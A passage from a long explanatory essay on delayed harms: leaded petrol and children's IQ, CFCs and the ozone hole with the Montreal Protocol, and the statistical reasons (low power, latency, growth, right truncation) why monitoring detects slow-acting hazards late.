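
The main objection was that children with more lead tended to differ in other ways, because poorer families often lived in older houses near busy roads. Needleman had adjusted for parents' intelligence, education and social position, among other things. Claire Ernhart, a psychologist who also studied lead, argued that the adjustments were inadequate and that he had excluded some children for poor reasons. In 1983 an expert panel convened by EPA concluded that the study neither supported nor refuted Needleman's claim. Needleman reanalysed the data and still found the link, and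 EPA later accepted the study as evidence.

Ernhart and another psychologist, Sandra Scarr, examined Needleman's records as experts for the defence in a lawsuit over lead pollution in Utah. In 1991 they accused him of scientific misconduct, alleging that he had chosen children and statistical models that made the effect look larger. A hearing board at the University of Pittsburgh, where he worked, found in 1992 that he had not committed misconduct. Needleman and Gee call the industry's campaign a character assassination, though Needleman is not a neutral source. The board's finding did not prove that his estimate was right, which required other researchers to find the same effect in other children.

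### The fall in blood lead

By 1979 American refiners were already removing lead from petrol, mostly because it ruins the platinum in catalytic converters, which clean exhaust gases. Carmakers planned to fit converters to meet the Clean Air Act of 1970, and new American cars needed unleaded petrol from 1975. In December 1973 EPA issued a separate rule to protect health, which limited the lead in all petrol. In *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation*, Bridbord and Hanson (2009) describe drafting it there. The Ethyl Corporation and DuPont persuaded a court to set the rule aside, but EPA won on appeal in 1976. Refiners later replaced some of the lead with other additives, including MTBE, which caused problems of its own.

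EPA formally recognised in 1977 that lead could damage the brain without causing obvious symptoms. If that counts as general acceptance, the recognition lag was about 52 years from Henderson's public warning. The first health rule came four years before acceptance, so the response lag is hard to give as a single number. American filling stations did not stop selling leaded petrol for road vehicles until 1995.

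Between 1976 and 1980 the lead used in American petrol fell by half, and the average American's blood lead fell by 37%, according to a national survey that tested people's blood throughout those years. The decline continued:

| Year | Average blood lead in American children (µg/dL) |
|---|---|
| 1976 | 13.7 |
| 1991 | 3.2 |
| 2000 | 2.0 |

*Lead in petrol* (1990) reports a close correlation between national blood lead figures and the use of lead in petrol. Some of the fall in blood lead had other causes, because manufacturers also stopped using lead in food can solder and new household paint. But petrol was a major source, although Ethyl employees had argued in 1974 that nearly all the lead in soil around houses came from paint. A study published in 1983 used isotopes to trace lead from petrol into the blood of people in northern Italy. In Minnesota, Mielke and his colleagues linked children's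 blood lead to lead in the soil, taking account of both traffic and the age of houses. The fall also disproved Kehoe's idea that typical levels were natural, since natural lead would not have disappeared along with the additive.

The fall also gave researchers a comparison group they had lacked: children with blood levels near 1 µg/dL, whom they could now study alongside children with several times as much. Lanphear and colleagues, including Needleman, did this in 2005 in an analysis that Needleman and Gee cite. They pooled data on 1,333 children from seven long-term studies in the United States, Mexico, Australia and Kosovo. The original researchers had measured the children's blood lead repeatedly from birth or infancy and tested their IQ at or near school age. The analysis adjusted for the mother's IQ and education, the home environment and birth weight.

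The fitted curve was steepest at the lowest levels. A rise in blood lead from a to b went with an average loss of about

2.7 × ln(b ÷ a) IQ points,

where ln is the natural logarithm. A rise from 1 to 10 µg/dL costs 6.2 points, and a further rise from 10 to 20 costs only 1.9. A study with no child below 10 would therefore have missed about three-quarters of the total loss at 20. This is close to the position researchers were in during the 1970s, when more than three-quarters of young American children had at least 10 µg/dL.

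Pooling studies gives a more precise average but cannot remove a bias they all share. Advisers to Britain's Medical Research Council raised this kind of objection in 1988. They accepted that lead and lower test scores went together but concluded that studies of this type could not prove harm at the levels then found in cities. Unmeasured differences between homes could still explain part of the effect, especially at the low end of the curve, where a small bias matters most. Animal experiments are evidence against poverty explaining the whole effect, because researchers found harm at doses comparable to those people received from the environment, and an experimenter can keep the animals' other conditions the same.

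American authorities lowered the blood lead level that prompted concern in children from 60 µg/dL in the 1960s to 10 in the early 1990s. *Estimating the burden of diseases attributable to lead exposure* gives the current reference value as 3.5. Researchers have not found a safe level.

### How a loss of a few points changes a population

When Needleman reported a difference of about five IQ points, the industry dismissed it as small. A difference that size is hard to detect in one child. A child who scores 98 instead of 103 is still average, and a child's score can change by several points from one test to the next. Nobody can observe what the child would have scored without the lead.

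The effect on a population is easier to see from the distribution of scores. IQ scores follow a bell-shaped curve, with an average of 100 and a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 15. A score of 70 is two standard deviations below the average, and about 2.3% of people fall below it. If every child loses five points, the average drops to 95. A score of 70 is then only 25 points below the average, or 1.67 standard deviations, and 4.8% of children fall below it. In a population of one million children, the numbers are:

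| Loss per child | Average IQ | Children below 70 | Children above 130 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 22,800 | 22,800 |
| 1 point | 99 | 26,600 | 19,400 |
| 3 points | 97 | 35,900 | 13,900 |
| 5 points | 95 | 47,800 | 9,800 |

When average IQ falls by five points, or 5%, the number of children scoring below 70 more than doubles, rising by 25,000 in every million. Most of these 25,000 would have scored between 70 and 75 without the loss, so no doctor would look for a special cause. The number scoring above 130 falls by more than half.

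The calculation assumes that every child loses the same amount, which leaves the spread of scores unchanged. Real losses vary with dose, and children who already face other disadvantages often take in more lead, which would push more of them below 70. The table also uses the scale for children without lead. If test-makers reset the average to 100 after the loss, about 2.3% of children would again score below 70. The increase would disappear from the statistics even though no child had recovered, so a count of children with low scores could not have warned anyone of the harm.

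Leonardo Trasande, who studies the costs of environmental disease, said in *Lead-Based Decorative Paints* that a parent does not notice the loss of one IQ point, but the same loss across 100,000 children affects the economy. In *Economic Costs of Childhood Lead Exposure in Low- and Middle-Income Countries*, Attina and Trasande (2013) put the yearly cost at $977 billion. They had to estimate blood lead for many countries from a statistical model, and they assumed that each lost IQ point reduces a child's lifetime earnings by about 2%. If the true figure were 1%, the cost would be half as large.

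### The end of leaded petrol and the harm that remains

Poorer countries kept using leaded petrol long after it disappeared from American roads, and makers of the lead additive fought to keep those markets. Needleman and Gee report that a British manufacturer's former executives bribed officials in Indonesia and Iraq to let sales continue. In July 2021, 98 years after the first sales, Algeria became the last country to stop selling leaded petrol for road vehicles. *Relation of blood lead levels and lead in gasoline* credits the United Nations Environment Programme and the World Health Organization with completing the removal of lead from petrol. Some small aircraft still burn leaded fuel.

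Lead that cars have already released persists in soil, and children take it in as dust. In 2005, Hurricane Katrina flooded about 80% of New Orleans and left cleaner sediment over much of the city. Mielke compared soil and blood tests from before and after the storm and found that lead had fallen in both. The flood also changed who lived in the city and which houses remained, so the sediment may not explain the whole decline. The result still supports covering contaminated soil where children play.

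Heart disease now accounts for most estimated deaths from lead. Lead raises blood pressure and seems to damage arteries in other ways, and these deaths come decades after the exposure that contributed to them. Older people who breathed lead from exhausts as children may therefore still develop heart disease from it, even where petrol has been unleaded for 30 years. Doctors can't tell whether lead caused a particular heart attack, so researchers estimate the number of deaths from blood lead levels and the average increase in risk.

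Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Trends in global burden of diseases attributable to lead exposure*, estimate that lead caused 530,000 deaths worldwide in 1990 (range 310,000 to 770,000) and 900,000 in 2019. Their figures come from the Global Burden of Disease study, an international project that estimates the causes of death and illness. *Global burden of cardiovascular disease attributable to lead exposure* uses the study's 2021 edition and describes the newer death estimates as substantially higher than earlier ones. *Environmental lead risk in the 21st century* cites an estimate that lead causes almost a third of the worldwide burden of intellectual disability with no other identified cause.

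In 2023, Bjorn Larsen and Ernesto Sánchez-Triana, economists working with the World Bank, estimated that lead caused about 5.5 million deaths from heart disease and stroke in 2019, with a range of 2.3 to 8.3 million. This is far more than the 2019 Global Burden of Disease estimate, which counted only deaths caused through raised blood pressure. Their estimate also included deaths caused in other ways, using risks observed among American adults. Including these deaths is reasonable if lead damages arteries directly, but Americans with more lead in their blood also tended to be poorer and to smoke more, and adjustments for such differences are never perfect. Both estimates also depend on modelled blood lead levels for countries that have tested few people.

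The same economists estimated that children under five lost 765 million IQ points to lead in 2019. Such estimates depend heavily on the blood lead level assumed to be harmless, because the curve from the pooled studies is steepest near zero. By that curve, a child at 5 µg/dL has lost 4.3 more points than a child at 1 µg/dL, but only 2.5 more than a child at 2 µg/dL.

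## CFCs: a harm predicted before it was observed

In 1928 General Motors asked Thomas Midgley, who had led its search for a cure for engine knock, to find a safer refrigerant. Household refrigerators used gases such as sulphur dioxide, methyl chloride and ammonia, and leaks had killed people in their homes. Midgley's team soon settled on CFC-12, a molecule of one carbon, two chlorine and two fluorine atoms. In 1930 he filled his lungs with the gas in front of an audience of chemists and blew out a candle with it, to show that it was neither poisonous nor flammable.

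He had better grounds for this claim than for his assurances about lead, because CFCs were safer in a kitchen than the gases they replaced. After the Second World War, manufacturers sold them in large quantities for use in refrigeration, aerosols and plastic foam, and as solvents. The atmospheric scientist Mégie (2006) argues in *From Stratospheric Ozone to Climate Change* that nobody could have applied the precautionary principle at that stage, because scientists did not work out what keeps stratospheric ozone in balance until the end of the 1960s.

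### How CFCs reach and destroy ozone

Natural processes remove most gases from the lower atmosphere. Rain washes out gases that dissolve in water, and a reactive molecule called hydroxyl breaks down many that contain hydrogen. CFCs hardly dissolve and contain no hydrogen. Sunlight near the ground cannot split them either, because the ozone and oxygen overhead absorb the short ultraviolet wavelengths that could. Winds therefore mix CFCs around the world and slowly carry them up into the stratosphere, the layer that holds most of the ozone. Mégie puts the average journey at three to five years.

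Above most of the ozone, the short-wave ultraviolet light is strong enough to break CFCs apart, and a cycle begins:

1. Light knocks a chlorine atom off the CFC: CCl₂F₂ + light → CClF₂ + Cl.
2. The chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from ozone: Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂.
3. The resulting chlorine monoxide meets a free oxygen atom and gives up its own: ClO + O → Cl + O₂.

The chlorine atom comes out of the third step unchanged and goes back to the second. Each round turns one ozone molecule and one free oxygen atom into two molecules of ordinary oxygen. One chlorine atom can destroy roughly 100,000 ozone molecules before it leaves the stratosphere, so a gas present at less than one part per billion can affect the whole ozone layer.

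The cycle pauses when chlorine reacts with methane to form hydrogen chloride, or when chlorine monoxide reacts with nitrogen dioxide to form chlorine nitrate. Neither product attacks ozone, and at any moment most of the chlorine is in one or the other. Some of the hydrogen chloride eventually sinks into the lower atmosphere, where rain removes it. Any forecast of ozone loss therefore depends on how much of the chlorine is active rather than held in these two compounds.

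### The prediction of 1974 and the aerosol ban

Chemists were already worried about the effect of supersonic aircraft on ozone. In 1970 Paul Crutzen had pointed out that nitrogen oxides could destroy it, and the planned fleets would have released these gases in the stratosphere. Mégie says the threat later turned out to be scientifically unfounded, but it had led researchers to study the chemistry.

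The British scientist James Lovelock had built a detector sensitive enough to find CFC-11, a close relative of CFC-12, in the air over the Atlantic in both hemispheres. The amounts suggested that nearly all of the gas ever released was still in the atmosphere. In 1973 he and his colleagues wrote that it posed no conceivable hazard, because they were thinking of its direct effects and it had none at such concentrations.

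Sherwood Rowland, a chemist at the University of California, Irvine, wondered what eventually happened to CFCs released into the air. He and Mario Molina, who had just joined his laboratory, looked for processes in the lower atmosphere that could remove them and found none that removed a significant amount. In June 1974 they concluded in *Nature* that CFCs would stay in the air for 40 to 150 years, break up in the stratosphere and release chlorine that would destroy ozone. They relied on laboratory chemistry and production figures rather than measurements of ozone, in which a small loss would have been hard to distinguish from natural variation between seasons and years.

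That December they called for a ban on CFCs in aerosol cans. Morris writes in *How the Montreal Protocol Applied the Age-Old Philosophy of the Precautionary Principle* that American shoppers began boycotting the sprays in 1975. Russell Peterson, a former DuPont chemist who chaired the White House's environmental council, argued that "chemicals are not innocent until proven guilty". The head of the Food and Drug Administration thought the choice was obvious, because the benefit was negligible and the possible harm catastrophic. Officials announced the American ban in 1976, the date Morris gives for it, and the rules took effect in 1978. Canada and some Nordic countries also restricted the sprays.

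The ban exempted a few uses, such as medical inhalers, and did not cover refrigeration, foam or solvents. But aerosols accounted for almost half of American CFC production, and they were the easiest use to give up, since products like deodorant could be sprayed with another propellant or a pump.

### Why pressure for more controls weakened

In 1980 the US Environmental Protection Agency proposed to limit the production of CFCs for all uses. The next administration let the proposal lapse, and the scientific estimates gave it little reason to hurry. The US National Academy of Sciences reported four times on how much ozone the world would eventually lose if CFC releases continued at about their current rate:

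| Year of report | Estimated eventual loss of ozone |
|---|---|
| 1976 | about 7% (range 2–20%) |
| 1979 | about 16% |
| 1982 | 5–9% |
| 1984 | 2–4% |

The estimates changed because chemists kept finding new reactions and remeasuring the speed of known ones. Shortly before the 1976 report, they realised that chlorine nitrate could store much of the chlorine, which lowered the predicted ozone loss. New measurements in the late 1970s implied that more hydroxyl was available to release chlorine from hydrogen chloride, so the prediction rose again. Later measurements reversed much of that increase.

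The central estimate fell from 16% to 3% in five years, which made controls look much less urgent to a government weighing their cost. But an estimate that had changed so much was a poor guide to the next one, and every figure in the table rested on the same incomplete list of reactions. Some people argued for acting anyway. Alan Miller, an environmental lawyer, told a US Senate committee in 1981 that waiting ten years would be costly. Mostafa Tolba, the head of the United Nations Environment Programme, warned governments in 1982 that proof might come only when the damage was already a legacy for future generations.

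### The ozone hole

The British Antarctic Survey had measured ozone at its Halley station since the 1950s. Its instrument, a Dobson spectrophotometer, compares the strength of sunlight at pairs of ultraviolet wavelengths, one of which ozone absorbs more strongly. The ratio gives the total ozone overhead in Dobson units. At ground-level pressure, 300 units of ozone would form a layer 3 millimetres thick.

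In the early 1980s Jonathan Shanklin was working through a backlog of Halley's ozone readings when he noticed that the spring values were falling. His colleague Joe Farman at first suspected the ageing instrument, so the survey sent out a replacement, which gave the same result. In May 1985 Farman, Shanklin and Brian Gardiner reported in *Nature* that the October average had dropped from about 300 units in the 1960s to about 200 in 1984, and they attributed the drop to chlorine from CFCs.

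Nobody had set up the Halley measurements to test Molina and Rowland's theory, and the European Environment Agency calls the discovery of the ozone hole "essentially serendipitous". Molina and Rowland's original work also gave no reason to look in Antarctica. They calculated that the effect would be largest about 40 kilometres up, where free oxygen atoms are plentiful, but the hole lies mostly between 12 and 20 kilometres.

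NASA's Nimbus 7 satellite had been measuring ozone worldwide since late 1978. Its software flagged values below 180 units as probable errors, since no one had ever recorded ozone that low, but it kept them, although a popular account says it deleted them. In 1984 NASA scientists noticed a large cluster of these flags over Antarctica. They checked the flagged values against data from the ground station at the South Pole, which had mistakenly reported normal ozone. The scientists were preparing to present their data at a conference when the British paper appeared. NASA then used the readings it had kept to map the loss, which covered an area larger than the continent.

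The forecasts had missed the hole because their models included only reactions between gases. In the Antarctic winter a ring of strong winds, the polar vortex, isolates the air over the continent. Below about −78 °C, thin clouds form there even in the dry stratosphere, and their particles provide surfaces on which the stored chlorine can react:

1. During the dark winter, the two storage compounds react on the cloud particles: ClONO₂ + HCl → Cl₂ + HNO₃. The nitric acid stays in the particles, so there is little nitrogen dioxide left to put the chlorine back into storage.
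2. When the sun returns in spring, it splits the chlorine molecules: Cl₂ + light → 2 Cl.
3. Each chlorine atom destroys an ozone molecule: Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂.
4. Two molecules of chlorine monoxide join to form Cl₂O₂. Sunlight breaks this up into two chlorine atoms and an oxygen molecule, and the third step begins again.

This version of the cycle needs no free oxygen atoms, so it can run low in the stratosphere, where they are scarce. It also explains why the loss was sudden, since reactions on the clouds made little difference until chlorine reached a critical level. Mégie puts that level at about 2 parts per billion, compared with 0.55 before industry added any, and says it was reached in 1980. A forecast that extended the ozone trend of the 1960s would not have predicted the hole.

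Susan Solomon and three colleagues, including Rowland, proposed the cloud reaction in 1986. That year Solomon also joined an expedition to the American base at McMurdo. The expedition's scientists said only that chlorine chemistry "probably" played an important role, and some researchers still thought that changing winds could explain the hole. In August and September 1987, NASA flew an aircraft into the hole and found that chlorine monoxide rose steeply where ozone fell.

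### How long CFCs stay in the air

A single equation describes how the amount of a gas in the air changes:

dB/dt = E − B/τ

Here B is the amount of the gas in the air, E is emissions per year, and τ is the lifetime, the average time a molecule stays in the air. The gas accumulates when emissions exceed B/τ, the amount that breaks down in a year. If emissions stop altogether, E is zero and the solution is

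B(t) = B₀ × e^(−t/τ),

where B₀ is the amount at the moment emissions stop. With a lifetime of 100 years, roughly that of CFC-12, the share left after 50 years is e^(−0.5), or about 61%. CFC-11 lasts about half as long.

| Years after emissions stop | Left with a 50-year lifetime | Left with a 100-year lifetime |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 82% | 90% |
| 25 | 61% | 78% |
| 50 | 37% | 61% |
| 100 | 14% | 37% |

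The equation also shows why a freeze or a modest cut achieves little. Mégie reports that CFC production grew by an average of 6% to 10% a year between 1950 and 1986. If emissions grow by 8% a year for a long time and the lifetime is 100 years, the air holds about eleven years' worth of current emissions, since 1 ÷ (0.08 + 0.01) is about 11. One hundredth of that breaks down each year, so natural removal offsets only 11% of emissions. Emissions would have to fall by 89% to stop the amount in the air from rising. If they halved and then stayed level, the amount would still eventually grow to about four and a half times its level at the time of the cut.

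For a CFC with a 50-year lifetime, emissions have to fall by 80%. Mégie reaches the same figure from detailed models, in which the stratosphere could take about 200,000 tonnes a year without passing the critical level. Annual emissions at the time were about a million tonnes.

When scientists first measured the harm, much of it was also still to come and could no longer be prevented. Foam and refrigerators release their CFCs years after manufacture, so Mégie puts the average delay between production and ozone loss at ten years. He estimates that the losses seen in the mid-1980s reflected less than a quarter of the CFCs emitted by then. That seems too low, because gas from spray cans reaches the stratosphere within about five years. With his ten-year delay and growth of 8% a year, the share would be a little under half. By either estimate, more than half of the gas had yet to affect the ozone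 layer.

### The Montreal Protocol and its amendments

Governments had signed the Vienna Convention in March 1985, two months before the British paper. It committed them to research and cooperation on the ozone layer but did not limit any chemical. In the Montreal Protocol of September 1987, richer countries agreed to freeze their use of five CFCs and then halve it by the end of the 1990s. They also agreed to freeze their use of halons, related gases that contain bromine and put out fires. Developing countries had ten more years to comply.

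Mégie calls this "half a solution" because a 50% cut could only slow the rise in chlorine. But the treaty required governments to review the controls as the science changed, and they soon tightened them. In London in 1990 they agreed to end CFC production in richer countries by 2000, and set up a fund to pay for the change in poorer ones. In Copenhagen in 1992 they brought the date forward to 1996. By then the main producers had substitutes to sell. Poorer countries had until 2010.

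Some of the first substitutes, called HCFCs, also contain chlorine, though most of it never reaches the stratosphere. Later amendments phase them out too. The next generation, HFCs, contains no chlorine but warms the climate. The Kigali Amendment of 2016 reduces their use, and the World Meteorological Organization says 164 parties have ratified it. The United Nations' Ozone Secretariat, which administers the treaty, says 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances have been phased out. In November 2026 the parties agreed on $695 million for the fund for 2027 to 2029, including $360 million in new money.

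### The world without the treaty, and with an earlier one

To estimate what the Protocol prevented, Paul Newman and colleagues at NASA (2009) simulated an atmosphere in which production of ozone-depleting substances kept growing by 3% a year. In their model, the world lost 17% of its ozone by 2020 and 67% by 2065, compared with 1980. A hole also appeared over the Arctic, and by 2065 fair-skinned people in a city such as Washington would burn after about five minutes in the summer sun.

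This simulation compares the treaty with a world in which nobody ever acts. That is unlikely, because governments would presumably have done something once the losses spread to places where people live. Martyn Chipperfield and colleagues (2015) studied the narrower question of the treaty's effect by 2013, and calculated that the Antarctic ozone hole would have been about 40% larger without it. This smaller effect is probably the better guide to what the treaty had achieved by then.

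Minh Ha-Duong, Mégie and Didier Hauglustaine modelled what would have happened if governments had acted sooner. In their scenario, the world halves CFC production in 1978, from 800,000 tonnes a year to 400,000, and halves it again about a decade later. Chlorine levels off in the early 1990s at about 1.9 parts per billion, compared with the 3.8 it actually reached in 1995. The ozone hole never forms in this scenario, and industry can keep using a small amount of CFCs for essential purposes almost indefinitely.

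The earlier cuts would have cost about $2 billion a year more during the first two decades and saved about $1 billion a year after 2010. With future costs discounted at 5% a year, the actual phase-out cost about $256 billion in 1997 dollars, and the early one would have cost 13% more. At a 2% discount rate, the difference shrinks to about 3%. These figures leave out the value of avoiding the ozone hole, so they understate the case for acting early.

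The scenario is less plausible politically. Even the first step would have required every major producing country to halve its output based on a theory, while several European governments were resisting much milder controls. The margin is also thin, since 1.9 parts per billion is only just below the level at which Mégie places the hole's appearance. Still, the model shows that cost was not a strong reason to wait.

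### Recovery dates and the CFC-11 emissions of 2018

WMO and the United Nations Environment Programme publish a scientific assessment of the ozone layer every four years. According to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*, the 2022 edition projected that ozone would return to 1980 levels in about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere if current policies continue. The executive summary of the next edition has appeared and the full report is due at the end of 2026, according to *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026), a web page from NOAA, the US government's ocean and atmosphere agency.

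Other estimates from 2026 put recovery later than those of 2022 did. The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026), a news report on findings from NOAA and NASA, puts the recovery of the Antarctic hole in the 2070s. One reason for the delay is that the treaty does not restrict ozone-depleting substances that factories use as raw material for other chemicals. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) explain in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* that negotiators had assumed only about 0.5% of this material would escape. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports that such emissions, together with space debris, could set recovery back by up to ten years.

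The size of the hole in any one year is weak evidence about these dates. WMO (2026) ranks the 2025 hole as the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992. The 2026 hole was the seventh largest since satellite monitoring began in 1979, which the Ozone Secretariat attributes mainly to an unusually strong polar vortex. Newman estimates that the same weather with the chlorine levels of 2000 would have produced a hole one to two million square miles larger.

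Recovery also depends on countries keeping to the treaty. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues at NOAA reported that the amount of CFC-11 in the air was falling only about half as fast as it had before 2012. Emissions can be inferred by rearranging the stock equation as E = dB/dt + B/τ. CFC-11 has a lifetime of 52 years, so about 1.9% of it breaks down each year. If the amount in the air falls by less than that, new emissions must make up the difference. Montzka's team estimated that emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year, although countries were reporting almost no production. Changes in the circulation of the stratosphere might account for as much as half of this apparent increase.

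Measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan showed that a large part of the rise came from eastern China, where investigators found foam manufacturers using the banned gas. China stepped up enforcement, and by 2019 global emissions had fallen back to about their earlier level. The stations could locate the source because they happened to be downwind. Large parts of the world, especially in the global South, have no such coverage. The parties discussed new stations in November 2026 but did not reach a decision.

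### Whether this was precaution

Morris presents the Montreal Protocol as the first complete application of the precautionary principle to the global environment. The dates partly support this. The United States banned most CFC aerosols seven years before anyone reported the ozone hole. Governments signed the Protocol about two weeks before NASA announced the results of its Antarctic flights, and Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later wrote that the negotiators had deliberately left the unexplained hole out of their discussions. Scientists did not generally accept that CFCs were to blame until 1988, which makes the recognition lag about 14 years, compared with about 32 for asbestosis.

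Before 1985, almost everything governments did about CFCs concerned spray cans. World production levelled off for some years after 1974, then began to climb again as other uses grew. Countries agreed to the first binding international cuts in 1987, two years after the ozone hole became news, and decided to end production after scientists had settled its cause. The hole very likely influenced the ministers who signed in 1987, even though negotiators kept it off the agenda.

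Governments seem to have taken precautions against illness but not against the loss of ozone. They did not wait for extra cases of skin cancer, which take decades to develop and which doctors could not have traced to CFCs. Mégie notes that as late as 2003 nobody had shown from measurements that ultraviolet radiation had increased outside the polar regions. To prevent the ozone hole, though, governments would have had to make deep cuts in CFCs in the 1970s, when they had only the theory to go on.

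Luck also helped. Farman (1990), in *Halocarbons and Stratospheric Ozone*, credited "good fortune rather than good judgement" for the prospect of an end to the problem. Bromine destroys ozone far more efficiently than chlorine. Crutzen pointed out in his 1995 Nobel lecture that if industry had developed bromine compounds instead of CFCs, there would have been an ozone hole everywhere and in every season by the 1970s, probably before chemists knew enough to explain it.

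## Why monitoring misses delayed harm

Some obstacles to detecting these harms were specific to one substance. Lead had reached every child, so researchers had no unexposed group for comparison, and the ozone hole formed where they had no theoretical reason to look. Other obstacles are statistical and affect the monitoring of any slow harm, even when investigators are honest and keep good records.

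### Too few cases, too early

A health study usually compares deaths in an exposed group with the number expected from death rates in the general population. Suppose investigators would expect 5 lung cancer deaths among a factory's workers during a study if the work were harmless. Chance alone could easily produce 7 or 8, so they raise an alarm only at 10 or more. A harmless factory would then set off a false alarm about 3% of the time. A threshold of 9 would raise that rate to about 7%, above the 5% that researchers conventionally accept.

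Suppose the work doubles the risk of lung cancer, but only 20 years or more after a worker starts. The study's power, its chance of detecting a real effect, then depends on how many of the 5 expected deaths fall in that later period.

| Share of expected deaths after year 20 | Average number of deaths if the work is harmful | Chance of 10 or more deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.5 | 5% |
| 50% | 7.5 | 22% |
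| 100% | 10 | 54% |

In the top row, 4.5 of the 5 expected deaths fall in years when the work has no effect. The work doubles the other 0.5 to 1, which raises the total only from 5 to 5.5. The investigators would miss the hazard about 19 times out of 20.

A bigger study does not help much by itself. With ten such factories, the investigators would expect 50 deaths if the work is harmless and 55 if it is harmful. They would need 63 to raise an alarm, and harmful work would produce that many only about 16% of the time. Counting only deaths more than 20 years after a worker started would help more. The investigators would then expect 5 deaths if the work is harmless and 10 if it is harmful, and their chance of detecting the hazard would rise to 54%. But this works only if some workers started more than 20 years ago. A new product has no such workers, so no study of it would be large enough.

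Gee and Greenberg warn that studies of slow cancers can have very low statistical power without 20 to 30 years of follow-up. Before Turner Brothers hired Doll in 1953, three in-house investigations had found no evidence of lung cancer among asbestos workers in the Rochdale district. Low power may partly explain those findings, but the company's doctor also admitted that his knowledge of statistics was "nil".

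### The latency lacuna at Rochdale

Doll's 1955 paper left open whether the dust controls that followed the 1931 rules had made the factory safe. Ten years later, he and the company's doctor, John Knox, published an update on the workers employed under those controls. They wrote that it was possible "that the specific occupational hazards to life have been completely eliminated", but that they could not yet assert this with confidence and needed more observations. According to Tweedale (2007), in *The Rochdale Asbestos Cancer Studies and the Politics of Epidemiology*, the company preferred the first part of this statement.

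The researchers had good reason for the caveat, because only 198 men had worked in the factory for 20 years or more by 1961, and the team had not traced everyone. Selikoff objected that they should have followed the men for at least 30 years.

Another eight and a half years of follow-up showed that dust control had reduced the hazard but not eliminated it. *A mortality study among workers in an English asbestos factory* (1977) covers 963 workers who started in 1933 or later. Lung cancer had killed 31 of them, compared with 19.3 expected, and five more had died of pleural mesothelioma. Chance would produce 31 or more lung cancer deaths less than 1% of the time. Nobody knew how much the workers had smoked, so smoking may explain part of the excess lung cancer, but not the mesotheliomas. These workers still suffered far less asbestos disease than those who started before 1933.

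When conditions change often, it takes longer to find out whether the current ones are safe. Britain limited white asbestos dust to 2 fibres per millilitre in 1969, to 1 in the early 1980s and to 0.5 in 1984, so nobody could work for 20 years under any one of these limits before the next replaced it. If a manufacturer changes a product every five years and its harm takes 20 years to appear, customers will be starting on the fifth version when the first injuries from the original come to light. The manufacturer can then truthfully say that nobody has shown the fifth version to be harmful.

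Sometimes the new conditions are safer. *Cohort studies history of the method ii retrospective cohort studies* (2022) describes a study of nickel refinery workers in which 11 had died of nasal cancer, when fewer than one such death was expected. The refinery had changed its process in 1923, long before anyone recognised a special hazard, and no man who started after that year developed nasal cancer. A manager who claimed in 1930 that the refinery no longer caused nasal cancer might have been right, but he could not have known it.

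One way to avoid the wait is to estimate the risk from today's exposure using deaths caused by past exposure. Julian Peto tried this for Rochdale in the 1970s, but there were no reliable dust measurements before the 1960s. He argued that average levels after 1931 had never exceeded 15 fibres per millilitre, while the company believed they had been as high as 26 in some jobs even in 1972. The company stood to benefit from the higher figure because, if risk is proportional to dust levels, attributing the same deaths to 26 fibres instead of 15 lowers the estimated risk at the legal limit of 2 by about 40%.

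### Growth hides most of the harm

The cases doctors see today come from exposure one latency period ago. If use of the product has grown since then, most of the exposure is too recent to have produced any cases.

Suppose cumulative exposure, the total since the product's launch, doubles every D years, and harm appears exactly L years after exposure. The total has doubled L/D times in the last L years, and only the exposure from before then has had time to cause visible harm. Therefore

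total exposure ÷ exposure whose effects have shown = 2^(L/D).

If cases appear 40 years after exposure and total exposure doubles every 10 years, total exposure doubles four times during that delay. It is therefore 16 times the exposure that has produced cases so far. For every case that has appeared, another 15 are committed harm, meaning that past exposure will cause them but they have not yet appeared.

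| Latency period | Exposure doubles every 5 years | Every 10 years | Every 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 2 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| 20 years | 16 | 4 | 2 |
| 40 years | 256 | 16 | 4 |

A short latency period gives no protection if use grows fast enough. If exposure doubles every six months, it will have grown 16-fold by the time a harm that takes two years to appear can be seen.

When use is steady, the share of exposure whose effects have not yet shown shrinks with time. With a latency period of 40 years, total exposure after 80 years is only twice the exposure whose effects have shown. If use keeps doubling every ten years, the ratio stays at 16. Delay after the warning also does more harm in this case, because ten years of argument would double the total exposure again.

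The formula assumes that every case takes the same time to appear. If half took 30 years and half took 50, the ratio would be about 13 instead of 16, because the 30-year cases would provide earlier evidence. Anyone who knows the latency period and the growth rate can allow for the hidden cases by multiplying the visible ones. But when a hazard is new, nobody knows its latency period, and estimates based on the first cases are too short.

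### Right truncation

Suppose a product injures 100 people a year from its launch. Half of the injuries appear after six months and half after 20 years, so the average delay is 10.25 years. A researcher who counts every injury that has appeared within five years of launch will find 225, all with a delay of six months. The researcher would naturally conclude that the product harms people quickly or not at all.

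| Years since launch | Quick injuries that have surfaced | Slow injuries that have surfaced | Average delay among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 225 | 0 | 0.5 years |
| 25 | 1,225 | 250 | 3.8 years |
| 50 | 2,475 | 1,500 | 7.9 years |
| 100 | 4,975 | 4,000 | 9.2 years |

Statisticians call this bias right truncation. It arises when researchers count only harms that have already appeared, which makes typical delays look shorter than they are. In the example, the estimate is wrong by a factor of 20 in the fifth year even though the records are complete and accurate. The average delay of 35.4 years among the Wittenoom asbestos workers was too low for the same reason.

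Growth makes the bias worse. If the cumulative number of injuries doubled every five years, slow injuries would settle at about 6% of the injuries that had surfaced, even though they make up half of all the injuries the product causes. The average delay among surfaced injuries would stay at 1.7 years for as long as the growth continued.

Researchers can reduce this error by grouping people according to when their exposure began and reporting how long they have followed each group. In the fifth year, the researcher in the example could report that, among injuries that appear within five years, the average delay is six months. Statistical adjustment can't reveal longer delays, because the records contain no information about them.

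### "No evidence of harm" and "evidence of no harm"

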